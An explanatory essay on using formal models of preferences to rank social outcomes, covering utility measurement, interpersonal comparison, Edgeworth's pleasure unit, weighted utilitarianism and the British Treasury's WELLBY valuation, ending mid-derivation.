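# Using a formal model of human preferences to optimise society: the measurement, prediction and aggregation problems

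## What calculating the best society would require

Welfare economics is the study of whether one arrangement of society is better than another for the people who live in it. One of its old aims is to answer that question by describing in numbers what people want, or how well their lives go, then combining the numbers and calculating which arrangement scores best. Economists, philosophers, officials and computer scientists have attempted parts of this, some in theory and some in deciding how to spend real money.

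The calculation has four steps, carried out by what economists call the planner, which may be a real ministry or a hypothetical decision-maker. First, the planner measures each person's utility, a number for each outcome that is higher when the person prefers the outcome or when it is better for them. What people prefer and what is better for them can differ, which causes considerable problems later. Second, the planner predicts how each policy would change those numbers. Third, the planner combines everyone's numbers into a single ranking. Finally, the planner finds the best feasible policy, meaning the best one that resources and technology allow.

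*Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) gives a modern version. A wellbeing measure turns an outcome x into a list of numbers, w₁(x), w₂(x), …, w_N(x), one for each of the N people in the society. A separate rule ranks the lists. Because a policy's outcome is uncertain, a further component ranks policies, treating each as a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each outcome. The framework does not supply these probabilities, and estimating them is the hard part of prediction.

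No planner can think through a whole possible future, so each outcome in this framework is a heavily simplified model of one. It describes each person by a bundle of attributes such as income, health and leisure, though studies of taxation often keep just consumption and leisure. In principle these attributes cover a person's entire life, but much of the economics literature uses a single period, which in effect assumes that everyone lives equally long and that nothing about them changes. More detail makes the model more accurate but harder to use, and Adler and Decancq concede that the literature has no rigorous account of how much to include.

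### What the numbers have to mean

A person's utility function assigns a number to each outcome. How much a planner can do with it depends on how much information the numbers contain.

Suppose Ann gives policy A a 6 and policy B an 8. If her utility function is ordinal, these numbers show only that she prefers B to A. She could have written 6 and 800, or any other two numbers in the same order, and the meaning would be the same. If her utility function is cardinal, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, as they are on a thermometer. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, though 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention.

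A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities or rankings into one ranking of outcomes for society. The most familiar one adds up the utilities. Another ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Most proposed functions satisfy the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the preferred outcome higher. The social optimum is the feasible outcome that a given social welfare function ranks highest. A different function may therefore give a different optimum, even with the same information about people's preferences.

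Now add Bob, and let these two be the whole of society.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Policy B | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The Pareto principle cannot rank A and B, because Ann prefers B and Bob prefers A. A has the higher total score, 13 to 12, because moving from A to B would raise Ann's score by 2 points and lower Bob's by 3.

But suppose Ann is a cautious scorer who bunches her answers together, so the differences she reports are half her true ones. A gap of 2 on her form is then as big as a gap of 4 on Bob's. If her score for A stays at 6, correcting her score for B raises it from 8 to 10. B now wins by 14 to 13, although Ann still prefers B and Bob still prefers A. B wins whenever Ann's true differences are more than one and a half times those she reports.

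Making each scale cardinal doesn't solve this. Ann's scores measure her own preferences equally well before and after the correction, and her choices for herself would be the same under either version. The planner lacks a rate for converting her points into Bob's. Setting one requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. People have long disputed whether anyone can make such judgements on evidence, and the dispute began in earnest with Edgeworth's proposal to measure pleasure in a common unit.

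Different social welfare functions also need different comparisons between people. Adding up scores requires comparable differences, while judging by the worst-off person requires comparable levels. Suppose Ann's original scores are accurate but Bob's are all 3 points too low, so that his true scores are 10 for A and 7 for B. The sum still favours A, by 16 to 15, because the difference between Bob's scores hasn't changed. But a planner who judges by the worst-off person switches from A to B. On the original scores, the lowest is Ann's 6 under A and Bob's 4 under B, so she picks A. After the correction, the lowest is still 6 under A but is now 7 under B, so she picks B. Adler and Decancq want a measure that supports both kinds of comparison, and they remark that in most economic writing on utility functions, comparability between people is either doubted or not discussed.

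### What the numbers record

Even if the planner has somehow fixed the exchange rate, it is still unclear what Ann's 8 measures. It might measure what she chooses, what she would choose if she knew the facts and reasoned consistently, how her life feels to her, or how well it goes. In ordinary cases these agree closely enough that people have used the single word "utility" for all of them.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which an observer infers from choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. The paper's example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works and one that gives him an electric shock every time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent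 between them, and a planner who knew only his choices would assign both toasters the same utility.

Most people don't have amnesia, so an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe with 32 ordinary participants is more telling. In the short trial, each participant held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to 15°C without telling them. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one plus some extra. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased by the end. In a second run with 37 new people, 65% chose it. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and give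 little weight to its length, so most participants chose the more painful trial because they disliked the memory of it less.

Kahneman and colleagues call their findings illustrative, since the episodes were short and the subjects had nothing to do but sit through them. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, extended the idea to public policy. They argued that people mispredict how changes in their lives will feel, partly because they underestimate how much they will adapt and partly because they exaggerate the importance of whatever they happen to be thinking about. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds the distinction appealing in theory but lacking significant evidence, which may lead back to decision utility as the standard. The cold-water trial does seem to show a real gap between choice and experience,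 but it would take other evidence to show that people misjudge jobs and houses in the same way, or as badly.

The same research also supports using informed preferences. When Kahneman and colleagues described a long and a short trial to people side by side, as hypothetical cases, nearly everyone chose the short one, so the mistake mostly disappeared once people could see the facts. Adler and Decancq call preferences corrected in this way "laundered". The planner asks how people would rank outcomes if they were well informed and met certain standards of consistency. Some would also remove sadistic preferences, which means correcting people's morals as well as their factual beliefs. Nobody can observe a laundered preference directly, so the planner has to estimate it using her own judgment of what people would want if they knew better.

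Even a perfectly informed preference may have little to do with the person's own good. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* describes a mildly hungry woman who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry and that this is worse for her. She has made no mistake that could be laundered out of her preference, but her choice wasn't aimed at her own wellbeing.

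### When a model of preferences is a model of wellbeing

Whether this matters depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word for what is ultimately good for a person, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). Theories of wellbeing are usually sorted into three families, a division that the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they feel no satisfaction or never find out. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

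A model of preferences is a model of wellbeing only for a desire theorist, and even then usually only after the preferences have been laundered. For a hedonist it is at best a model of something that tends to accompany wellbeing, and the amnesiac's toasters are a case where it doesn't. Adler and Decancq side with preferences on grounds of autonomy. If a man prefers his present situation to the one a policy would put him in, and the planner scores the new one higher, she is replacing his judgement of his own life with hers. They accept that philosophers contest the link between preferences and wellbeing, and their framework doesn't depend on that link.

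Measuring experience instead also requires value judgements. Kahneman and colleagues score an episode by adding up its moments, with pleasure above a neutral zero and pain below it, and suggest that a "benevolent social planner" could maximise the total. This method ignores order, so a life that begins in misery and ends happily scores the same as its reverse, though many people think the first is better. Mitrouchev questions the assumption that order doesn't matter, and the related assumption that the value of one stretch of experience doesn't depend on the stretches around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with length, in which a soul must choose between eighty years as a fulfilled human being and life as an oyster, with one faint pleasure that lasts as long as the soul likes. On simple addition, a long enough oyster life is the better choice. Some people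 accept that, but many don't. Measurement can't settle whether experience is what counts, and Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis applies only where a "separate value judgment" has already been made that it is.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has proposed a way for the planner to avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing. She can treat people's choices as evidence of their wellbeing, as long as they have true beliefs about their options, judge competently what is good for them, and are aiming at it. To tell when those conditions hold, she needs only truisms common to every theory, such as that illness makes people worse off. The conditions don't hold for a smoker who wants to quit but can't, or for the woman with the sandwich. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman also argues that happiness is too ambiguous to replace preference satisfaction as the economist's measure.

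Hersch replies that the same commonplaces would equally justify using life-satisfaction surveys, or statistics on life expectancy and literacy, as evidence of wellbeing. The planner needs help choosing between these measures only when they disagree, and Hausman's argument then gives her no reason to favour choices. This objection seems right, and asking people directly doesn't avoid it. Adler points out in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that a planner can use the same survey answers as evidence of what people prefer or of what they experience.

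### Nine attempts at parts of the calculation

Nine attempts, from 1881 to the present, test different steps of the calculation. Two concern measurement: the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to count pleasure in a common unit, and the price that the British Treasury puts on a point of life satisfaction. A forecast of how San Francisco commuters would choose to travel tests prediction, as does the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how individual lives would turn out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi proved what is and isn't possible when many preferences are combined into one ranking, while other economists avoid that problem by treating a whole economy as one person. Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments tests both measurement and combination, because the state had to put numbers on health and then deal with the resulting ranking. Soviet plans to compute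 the economy test whether anyone can solve for the optimum at the scale of a country. The theory of the optimal income tax addresses how to solve for it when people can hide how much they are able to earn, which the planner needs to know.

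## Edgeworth's proposal to measure pleasure in a common unit

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, proposed in 1789 that lawmakers judge an act by the pleasure and pain it causes. They would take one affected person at a time and estimate how intense each pleasure or pain would be, how long it would last, how certain it was, how soon it would come and whether it would lead to others. After subtracting that person's pains from their pleasures, they would do the same for everyone else and add up the results. Bentham listed pleasures as different as those of the senses, piety and malevolence, and thought they could all go into the same sum. This requires a common unit, and Bentham briefly discussed using the faintest noticeable pleasure. About ninety years later, Francis Edgeworth built a theory on that unit.

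### The just perceivable increment

Edgeworth borrowed his unit from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. If an experimenter slowly adds to a weight that a person is holding, there is a smallest addition the person can notice. Psychologists call this the just noticeable difference. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth assumed that pleasure rises in steps of this kind, and that each step is worth the same, whoever feels it and whatever causes it.

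Total pleasure then has three dimensions: intensity, time and the number of people. If three people each feel four steps above zero for ten minutes, the total is 3 × 4 × 10 = 120. Edgeworth had already given the general formula in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) as ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, where dn is one individual, dt an instant of time and dp a just perceivable increment of pleasure. To apply it, the planner adds up the steps for every person at every moment.

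Edgeworth argued that all just perceivable steps are equal because, if someone preferred one step to another, the preferred step would have to be more pleasant, and so would contain at least two perceivable steps instead of one. He admitted that the equality was "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one of them. The argument has some force inside one mind, where the same person can compare both steps, but much less between Ann and Bob, because nobody feels both Ann's step and Bob's.

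Edgeworth thought two of his dimensions were easy to measure, since a census counts people and a clock measures time. For intensity he imagined a machine, the hedonimeter, that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was feeling and plot it as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's happiness over the period. No such machine existed, and he conceded that nobody could count the units. He thought it was enough to see that there was more pleasure in one case than in another, because much of the mathematics of maximising needs only loose facts of this kind, such as whether a quantity grows more slowly as it gets larger.

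The economist William Stanley Jevons had accepted calculations about one person's pleasures but denied that anyone could compare different people's. Edgeworth replied that a person who weighs yesterday's pleasure against tomorrow's faces the same difficulties. He granted that we are less certain about other people's feelings than our own, but argued that we can observe many more of them, and that averaging many rough measurements can be as good as making one precise one. That holds when the errors are random, but if Bob shows half as much delight as Ann when they feel the same pleasure, watching him for longer won't reveal that difference.

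### More for people who enjoy more

Edgeworth used his unit to ask how a society should divide a fixed stock of wealth to get the most happiness from it. He assumed that each extra bit of wealth adds less pleasure than the last. He also assumed that people differ in their capacity for pleasure, and that someone with a greater capacity gets more pleasure both from the same wealth and from the same addition to it.

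Everyone starts with the minimum wealth that makes life neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest is handed out in small amounts. The first amount goes to one of the people most capable of pleasure, because it produces the most pleasure for them, and the next goes to another person in that group. As these people get richer, they gain less from each addition, until someone with the next highest capacity would gain more and starts to receive wealth too. By the end, the last bit of wealth adds the same pleasure for everyone who received any. People with equal capacity have equal wealth, and those with greater capacity have more.

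He compared this to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency. An engine's share should depend on how much work it does with the next unit of fuel, which may not match how much it does in total. Edgeworth accepted that people who enjoy affection and virtue might be happier on a bare minimum than sensual people on any fortune, while sensual people might gain more from each addition to their wealth. In that case, the sensual people should get more.

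He applied similar reasoning to work and population. He thought that those who tire least should do the most work, and that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible while those below it should have none. However, he wanted the highest scientific certainty before anyone sacrificed the present generation to the future in this way. He also found a utilitarian basis for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex" in supposed differences of capacity. But he thought that in a famine the shares should be nearly equal, even between people of unequal capacity, because no refined pleasure could make up for extreme want.

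Neither *Mathematical Psychics* nor the earlier article contains measurements of anyone's capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth relied on the claims that this capacity rises with evolution and that people who enjoy the "higher pleasures" are generally the most capable of happiness. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces his conclusions to a hierarchical view of evolution that made social inequality look natural. It also contrasts him with John Stuart Mill, who considered counting everyone equally part of what utility meant, whereas Edgeworth treated equal shares as one possible result of the calculation.

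### The case against comparing satisfactions

Economists gave up the common unit in two stages. They first found that they could explain choices without it. The American economist Irving Fisher agreed with Edgeworth that economics needed a workable measure of utility, but he thought economists should infer utility from what people do instead of looking for a basis in physiology (Colander, 2007, *Retrospectives*).

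The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto went further and dispensed with the quantity. One curve joins all the combinations of bread and wine that Ann likes equally well, another joins combinations that she likes better, and so on. With a given income and given prices, she buys the combination on the highest curve she can afford. The prediction depends only on the order of the curves, so a theory of what people buy needs only ordinal utility. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, says it is widely held that ordinal utility leaves the sizes of differences undefined. Economists who accept that can't ask whether Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss.

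The British economist Lionel Robbins made a separate argument, in 1932 and again in 1938, that no observation could settle which of two people gets more satisfaction. Suppose Ann and Bob would each give up an hour of leisure for £20. This shows how each ranks money and leisure. But all their choices, including this one, are compatible with Ann feeling everything ten times as intensely as Bob, or the reverse. Asking them doesn't help, because neither can look into the other's mind to check that they mean the same thing by "very pleased".

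Robbins told a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this claim, but saw no way to disprove it by the methods that settle other factual disputes. Robbins was willing to count people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists recognised this as an ethical assumption. The story is a problem for Edgeworth because his argument for unequal shares had the same form as the Brahmin's and hardly better evidence.

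### Comparing minds by ordinary inference

Ng, an economist who has defended comparing utility between people since the 1970s, accepts that the theory of demand can do without such comparisons, but argues that a planner choosing between policies can't. To show that they make sense, *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024) asks the reader to imagine being bitten by a harmless ant, and then being thrown into boiling water. Most people would agree that the reader's preference for the bite over the boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's own preference for not being bitten. Closer cases are harder to judge, but Ng argues that this practical difficulty doesn't make comparison impossible in principle.

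Pearce (2021) makes a similar argument in *Individual and Social Welfare*, using an example with five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer option x to option y, and the fifth prefers y. A planner who knows only this will probably choose x. She then learns that the four children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, and that the fifth child has an illness that will kill her painfully under x and be cured under y. None of the five rankings has changed, but nearly anyone would now choose y. Pearce calls a ranking "just a shadow" of what the options are like for the person. The planner has to guess at the experiences themselves, and Pearce thinks she should use whatever information improves her guesses.

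Doctors make such guesses constantly, and Kahneman and colleagues describe a study that checked some of them. In the study, 53 patients had a colonoscopy without rating their pain during it, while an observer estimated each patient's discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's highest and last estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The observer couldn't have done so well if patients had rated their pain on very different scales.

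A sceptic who says the observer only learned which behaviour goes with which rating would also have to say we can't know that a screaming patient is in pain, which hardly anyone accepts. Imprecision is a more serious problem. In the example of Ann and Bob, the best policy changed once Ann's true differences were more than one and a half times those she reported. The planner can't tell from extreme cases like boiling water and dying children whether the right figure for her is 1.4 or 1.6.

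### A unit hidden in choices

More recently, economists have tried to recover Edgeworth's unit from choices alone. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) start by rejecting the textbook assumption that if Ann is indifferent between two cups of coffee, and between the second and a third, she must be indifferent between the first and the third. If each cup in a long row has one more grain of sugar than the last, Ann can't tell any cup from the next. The assumption then implies that she doesn't care how much sugar is in her coffee, which is absurd.

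A better model gives a person a utility function u and a threshold δ. She prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ. The economist can no longer relabel her utilities freely, because the number of thresholds between two outcomes must stay the same. Psychologists usually set the threshold at the difference a person detects 75% of the time.

This gives each person a scale, and Argenziano and Gilboa connect the scales with a principle they call Consistency. If a change affects only Ann, society prefers it exactly when Ann does, and if she can't tell the difference, society treats it as negligible too. It follows that raising Ann by one of her thresholds raises society by exactly one of its own, and the same goes for Bob. The planner can therefore get from one allocation to another by moving one person one threshold at a time, and count the moves. For outcomes that lie whole thresholds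 apart, society's ranking must follow the sum

u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + u_N/δ_N.

Someone with a smaller threshold gets a larger weight. The result is surprising because Argenziano and Gilboa didn't assume addition at the start. They acknowledge that Consistency introduces the comparison between people, and describe the principle as "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference). Choice data can show how many thresholds Ann and Bob each have between two outcomes. But the claim that their thresholds should count equally is still an ethical premise, as Robbins said it would have to be.

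Ng had reached the same formula in 1975 from a different principle, roughly that society gains whenever at least half its members notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this principle would justify taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will, which feels like deception. Their own principle also has an odd consequence. Suppose a policy raises both Ann and Bob by exactly one threshold. Neither can tell, because people notice only changes larger than one threshold. But society has risen by two of its own thresholds, so it must prefer the policy. If the reason for ignoring small changes is that they are "too close to be worth worrying about", it's strange for society to count a change that none of its members can detect.

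### Why finer discrimination should count for more

Some numbers show how much depends on the thresholds. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, use Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is roughly a fixed percentage of its size. Suppose this also holds for income, and that Ann notices increases of 10% while Bob notices only increases of 20%. Starting from 10,000, Ann's steps take her to 11,000, 12,100 and so on. The number of steps up to 40,000 is

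- for Ann, ln(40,000/10,000) ÷ ln(1.10) = 1.386 ÷ 0.0953, or about 14.5
- for Bob, ln(40,000/10,000) ÷ ln(1.20) = 1.386 ÷ 0.1823, or about 7.6.

The same rise in income is worth nearly twice as much when it goes to Ann as when it goes to Bob. Using fractions here assumes a smooth scale, which goes slightly beyond the theorem. To get the largest total from 50,000, a planner would give Ann about 32,800 and Bob about 17,200. If both noticed 10% steps, each would get 25,000.

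The method does favour the poor when people are equally sensitive. If two people both notice 10% steps, and 1,000 is moved from the one on 40,000 to the one on 10,000, the richer person loses about 0.27 of a step and the poorer one gains a full step. Argenziano and Gilboa take this as support for the method, since it matches the common feeling that a rich person can give up $100 more easily than a poor one. They apply the same reasoning to reserved parking for disabled drivers. A driver who uses a wheelchair notices every extra hundred metres, while another driver may not, so the wheelchair user gets the space.

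Argenziano and Gilboa give a counterexample themselves. A connoisseur, perhaps because he was rich enough to develop his taste, can tell an exquisite bottle of wine from an ordinary one, and a layperson can't, so the formula gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They answer that the example leaves out time. If drinking good wine would teach the layperson to appreciate it, society should give her some now so that it later has two "jnd-producing engines" instead of one.

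That answer works only if she can learn; otherwise the connoisseur still gets the wine. Even if she can, her share is justified as an investment in future pleasure, which isn't why most people think she should have some. Sensitivity also depends on things other than taste. Someone whose depression has dulled every difference in their life would have few noticeable steps and so a weak claim on resources. The parking example is convincing because the more sensitive person is also in greater need.

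Noticing a difference may not be the same as caring about it, so a person who notices more steps doesn't necessarily feel more pleasure. Ann may notice a 10% rise because she checks her bank balance every morning, while each of Bob's rarer steps may please him more. Edgeworth ruled this out by assuming that all steps contain equal pleasure, but choice data can't confirm that assumption. People could also fake sensitivity. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that Bob could claim that climbing two steps takes him enormous mental effort, but they leave that problem aside.

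### Adding up moments, and what instruments can show

The hedonimeter was meant to record feelings directly rather than infer them from choices. To use its record, a planner needs a justification for adding the pleasure of one moment to that of another. Kahneman and colleagues identified three conditions that justify this. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience must leave its total unchanged. Making any moment more pleasant must never lower the total. Swapping one part of an experience for a part with a higher total must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after. They proved that these conditions hold exactly when each level of pleasure has a value, with zero for neutral, and experiences rank by the sum of those values over time.

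The planner can start with only the order of the pleasure levels and the zero point, because comparing durations then shows how much each level is worth. If one minute of an intense pleasure is as good as two minutes of a mild one, the intense pleasure has twice the value per minute.

Kahneman and colleagues defend the last condition by saying that the planner adds up feelings, not activities. A strenuous walk is more appealing after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis, so the afternoon's value seems to depend on what came before. They reply that the tennis has already affected how the walk feels. They also assume that the scale stays the same from one experience to another, though they expect this to fail in radical cases, such as comparing someone's experiences as a baby with those as an adult.

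These conditions concern one person's life. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, also use time to measure pleasure, and they ask what a planner can do with several people's scales when each has a true zero but its own unit. They propose multiplying people's scores instead of adding them. Take Ann's original scores of 6 for policy A and 8 for policy B, and Bob's 7 and 4, and suppose that zero means neutral for both. A wins on the sum, by 13 to 12, and on the product, by 42 to 32. Halving Ann's unit doubles her scores to 12 and 16. B then wins on the sum, by 20 to 19, but A still wins on the product, by 84 to 64, because both products have doubled. The planner can therefore compare products without an exchange rate between Ann's unit and Bob's. Skyrms and Narens acknowledge that pain makes multiplying problematic. Two negative scores have a positive product, so a policy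 that made both Ann and Bob miserable could score well.

An instrument might be able to find the exchange rate instead. In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues expected bodily measures of stress and pleasure to supplement people's reports, and pointed to objective measurements of subtle facial expressions. The measures agreed only imperfectly, and Kahneman and colleagues suggested relying on what they had in common. Such readings can be taken continuously without interrupting the person, and they don't depend on memory, which gives duration little weight.

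A brain scanner records blood flow, and researchers learn which patterns accompany pleasure by asking people how they feel. Suppose Ann rates her pleasure at 6 and Bob rates his at 8, but their scans show the same pattern. Bob may feel more pleasure, or he may just use bigger numbers. The scans support the second explanation only if similar brain states produce similar feelings in different people. That assumption is reasonable, and Edgeworth relied on a version of it in 1879, when he adopted the psychologist Alexander Bain's rule of accepting "identical objective marks as showing identical subjective states".

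## The British Treasury's price for a point of life satisfaction

A planner could ask people how satisfied they are with their lives instead of measuring their pleasure from moment to moment. Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked in a national survey, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). An increase of one point for one person for one year is a WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year. In 2021 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, put a price on a WELLBY.

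The British Treasury values a point of life satisfaction at £13,000 in 2019 money, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Officials use this figure in cost-benefit analysis, where they express as many of a proposal's effects as they can in pounds and subtract the costs from the benefits. Government departments must follow the Treasury's manual for this, the Green Book, when they plan significant spending. Loneliness and trust matter a great deal to people but have no market price. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to the Green Book, explains how to account for such things using survey answers.

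### Where the £13,000 comes from

Two civil servants, Sara MacLennan and Iven Stead, set out the reasoning in the UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021). They derived the low value from an existing government figure. The government values a QALY, a year of life in full health or the equivalent, at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their satisfaction at about 8 on average. MacLennan and Stead assumed that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead, so a year in full health is worth 8 − 1 = 7 points, and one point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

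The 8 comes from national surveys, but the 1 is close to a guess. A small British study had found that people become indifferent between living and dying at about 2. MacLennan and Stead thought this might be too high, because only about 0.01% of people take their own lives and many more rate their satisfaction at 2 or below. That isn't strong evidence, since people may stay alive out of fear or for their children. MacLennan and Stead acknowledged the uncertainty and asked for more research. Using 2 instead of 1 would raise the price to £11,693, and using 0 would lower it to £8,770.

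The high value comes from an experiment by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, in which 282 people each made ten choices between two options. From their choices he estimated how life satisfaction depends on household income. He assumed that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra pound does less for someone who already has more:

satisfaction = a + β ln(M),

where M is income and β is the strength of the effect. One more pound adds β/M points, so a point costs M/β pounds, at least for small changes. With β = 1.96 and average earnings of £30,673, a point costs about £15,600, which MacLennan and Stead rounded to £16,000. The recommended £13,000 is halfway between the two rounded values.

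One step in this calculation looks wrong. MacLennan and Stead converted Fujiwara's estimate of 1.25 from a 1 to 7 scale to a 0 to 10 scale by multiplying it by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. But the first scale has six steps and the second has ten, so multiplying by 10/6 would match the ends of the scales. This would give a high value of about £14,700.

### A small appraisal

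Suppose a council proposes a befriending scheme for 400 lonely people, at a cost of £1.4 million in 2019 prices. A randomised trial of a similar scheme raised life satisfaction by an average of 0.3 points for a year. The council can therefore expect 400 × 0.3 × 1 = 120 WELLBYs.

| Price of a WELLBY | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £1.20 million | −£0.20 million |
| £13,000 | £1.56 million | +£0.16 million |
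| £16,000 | £1.92 million | +£0.52 million |

The scheme breaks even at £1.4 million ÷ 120, or £11,667 per WELLBY. It is worth doing at the Treasury's central price but not at the low price. If MacLennan and Stead had accepted 2 as the life satisfaction score at which life is as bad as death, the scheme would just pass at the low price too.

The price of a point is the same whatever a person's income or initial life satisfaction, so a rise from 3 to 4 is valued the same as a rise from 8 to 9. MacLennan and Stead preferred a constant price because it is easy to apply and treats rich and poor people equally. They accepted that it gives no extra weight to people who are miserable to begin with.

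A constant price also leaves out the curve in Fujiwara's formula. Under the formula, someone earning £30,673 would need about £13,200 to make up for losing 0.7 points, while seven such people who lost 0.1 points each would need only about £11,200 between them. For gains, one large change is worth less than seven small ones with the same total. MacLennan and Stead doubted that these differences, which come from the falling value of extra income, reflect what society cares about. They recommended using the curve only in a second calculation, for policies that change a person's satisfaction by more than half a point.

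### What lottery winners would imply

Other evidence would have given a price about six times as high. Lotteries provide useful evidence because chance decides who gets the money. A Swedish study of people who had won more than $100,000 found that β was only 0.35 to 0.50 in the long run. A lower β means that money raises satisfaction less, so it takes more money to gain a point. According to the UK government's discussion paper, a β of 0.35 would make a WELLBY worth around £80,000. The befriending scheme would then produce benefits of £9.6 million, nearly seven times its cost.

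MacLennan and Stead had several reasons for not using this figure. Lottery winners don't choose between money and something else, as people do when they pay for a quieter street. The wins were also much larger than the changes most policies bring, and people tend to feel a loss of money more strongly than a gain. Their main reason was that the figure was inconsistent with the government's other prices. At £80,000, one WELLBY would be worth more than a year of healthy life, which is supposed to contain seven of them. A government that used both prices would spend far more on raising satisfaction than on preventing deaths, without having decided that raising satisfaction was more important.

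Consistency is a sensible requirement, but it means the Treasury's calculation combines two kinds of utility that Kahneman and colleagues separated. The number of points comes from what people report about their lives after an event, and each point is then converted to pounds using what people say beforehand they would choose or pay. MacLennan and Stead conceded that people often mispredict what will make them satisfied, and that long-run evidence from lottery winners might be more accurate.

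They also noted that earlier attempts to price things entirely from satisfaction data had given unrealistic results, such as about £50 for a visit to the cinema. A price like that could mean the method is wrong, or that people overestimate what they would get from keeping the money. Comparing the price with what people already pay can't show which explanation is right.

### The price in 2026

By September 2025, a WELLBY was worth £15,920 in 2024 prices, according to *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025), a policy brief from the London School of Economics. Officials who use that figure must also state costs in 2024 prices. The Treasury issued a new Green Book in February 2026 that is 40% shorter than the last one, according to *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026). *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026) keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the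 separate wellbeing guidance for its latest value.

That guidance still dates from 2021. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. She pointed to the existing guidance and the new Green Book and promised a meeting with a minister, but did not promise an update, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

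The Treasury doesn't use the price to find a social optimum. It tells officials to compare totals only between options with the same objective, such as two ways of reducing loneliness, and not between a befriending scheme and a road. Even then, officials must also consider risks, effects they can't price, and who gains and who loses. The final decision-makers then judge how much each of these should count.

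### Whether the steps are equal

Adding up WELLBYs makes sense only if the survey question measures wellbeing, different people use the scale in the same way, and each step on the scale represents the same amount of satisfaction. Most published research on life satisfaction assumes the steps are equal, although until recently economists had little direct evidence on how people interpret the scale.

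Suppose two groups of people rate their satisfaction as low, middle or high.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B | 30% | 35% | 35% |

If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, group B has the higher average, at 1.05 to group A's 1.00. But the researcher doesn't know that "middle" is exactly halfway. If it is closer to "high", the scores might be 0, 1.5 and 2, and then group A has the higher average, at 1.30 to 1.225. Both sets of scores keep the answers in order, so the answers alone can't show which group is more satisfied on average. Medians don't depend on the spacing, but here the median answer in both groups is "middle", and a planner who wants to add up satisfaction needs averages anyway.

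In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that some change of spacing can reverse virtually any result of this kind. The change may have to be extreme, and in some cases it is impossible without further assumptions. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik worked out in 2023 when changing the scores can reverse a result. They divided the scale at each possible point and compared the groups above and below it. In the example, 80% of group A and 70% of group B answered above "low", so A is ahead. Only 20% of group A answered "high", against 35% of group B, so here B is ahead. B's lead in the average is therefore

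0.15 × (gap from middle to high) − 0.10 × (gap from low to middle).

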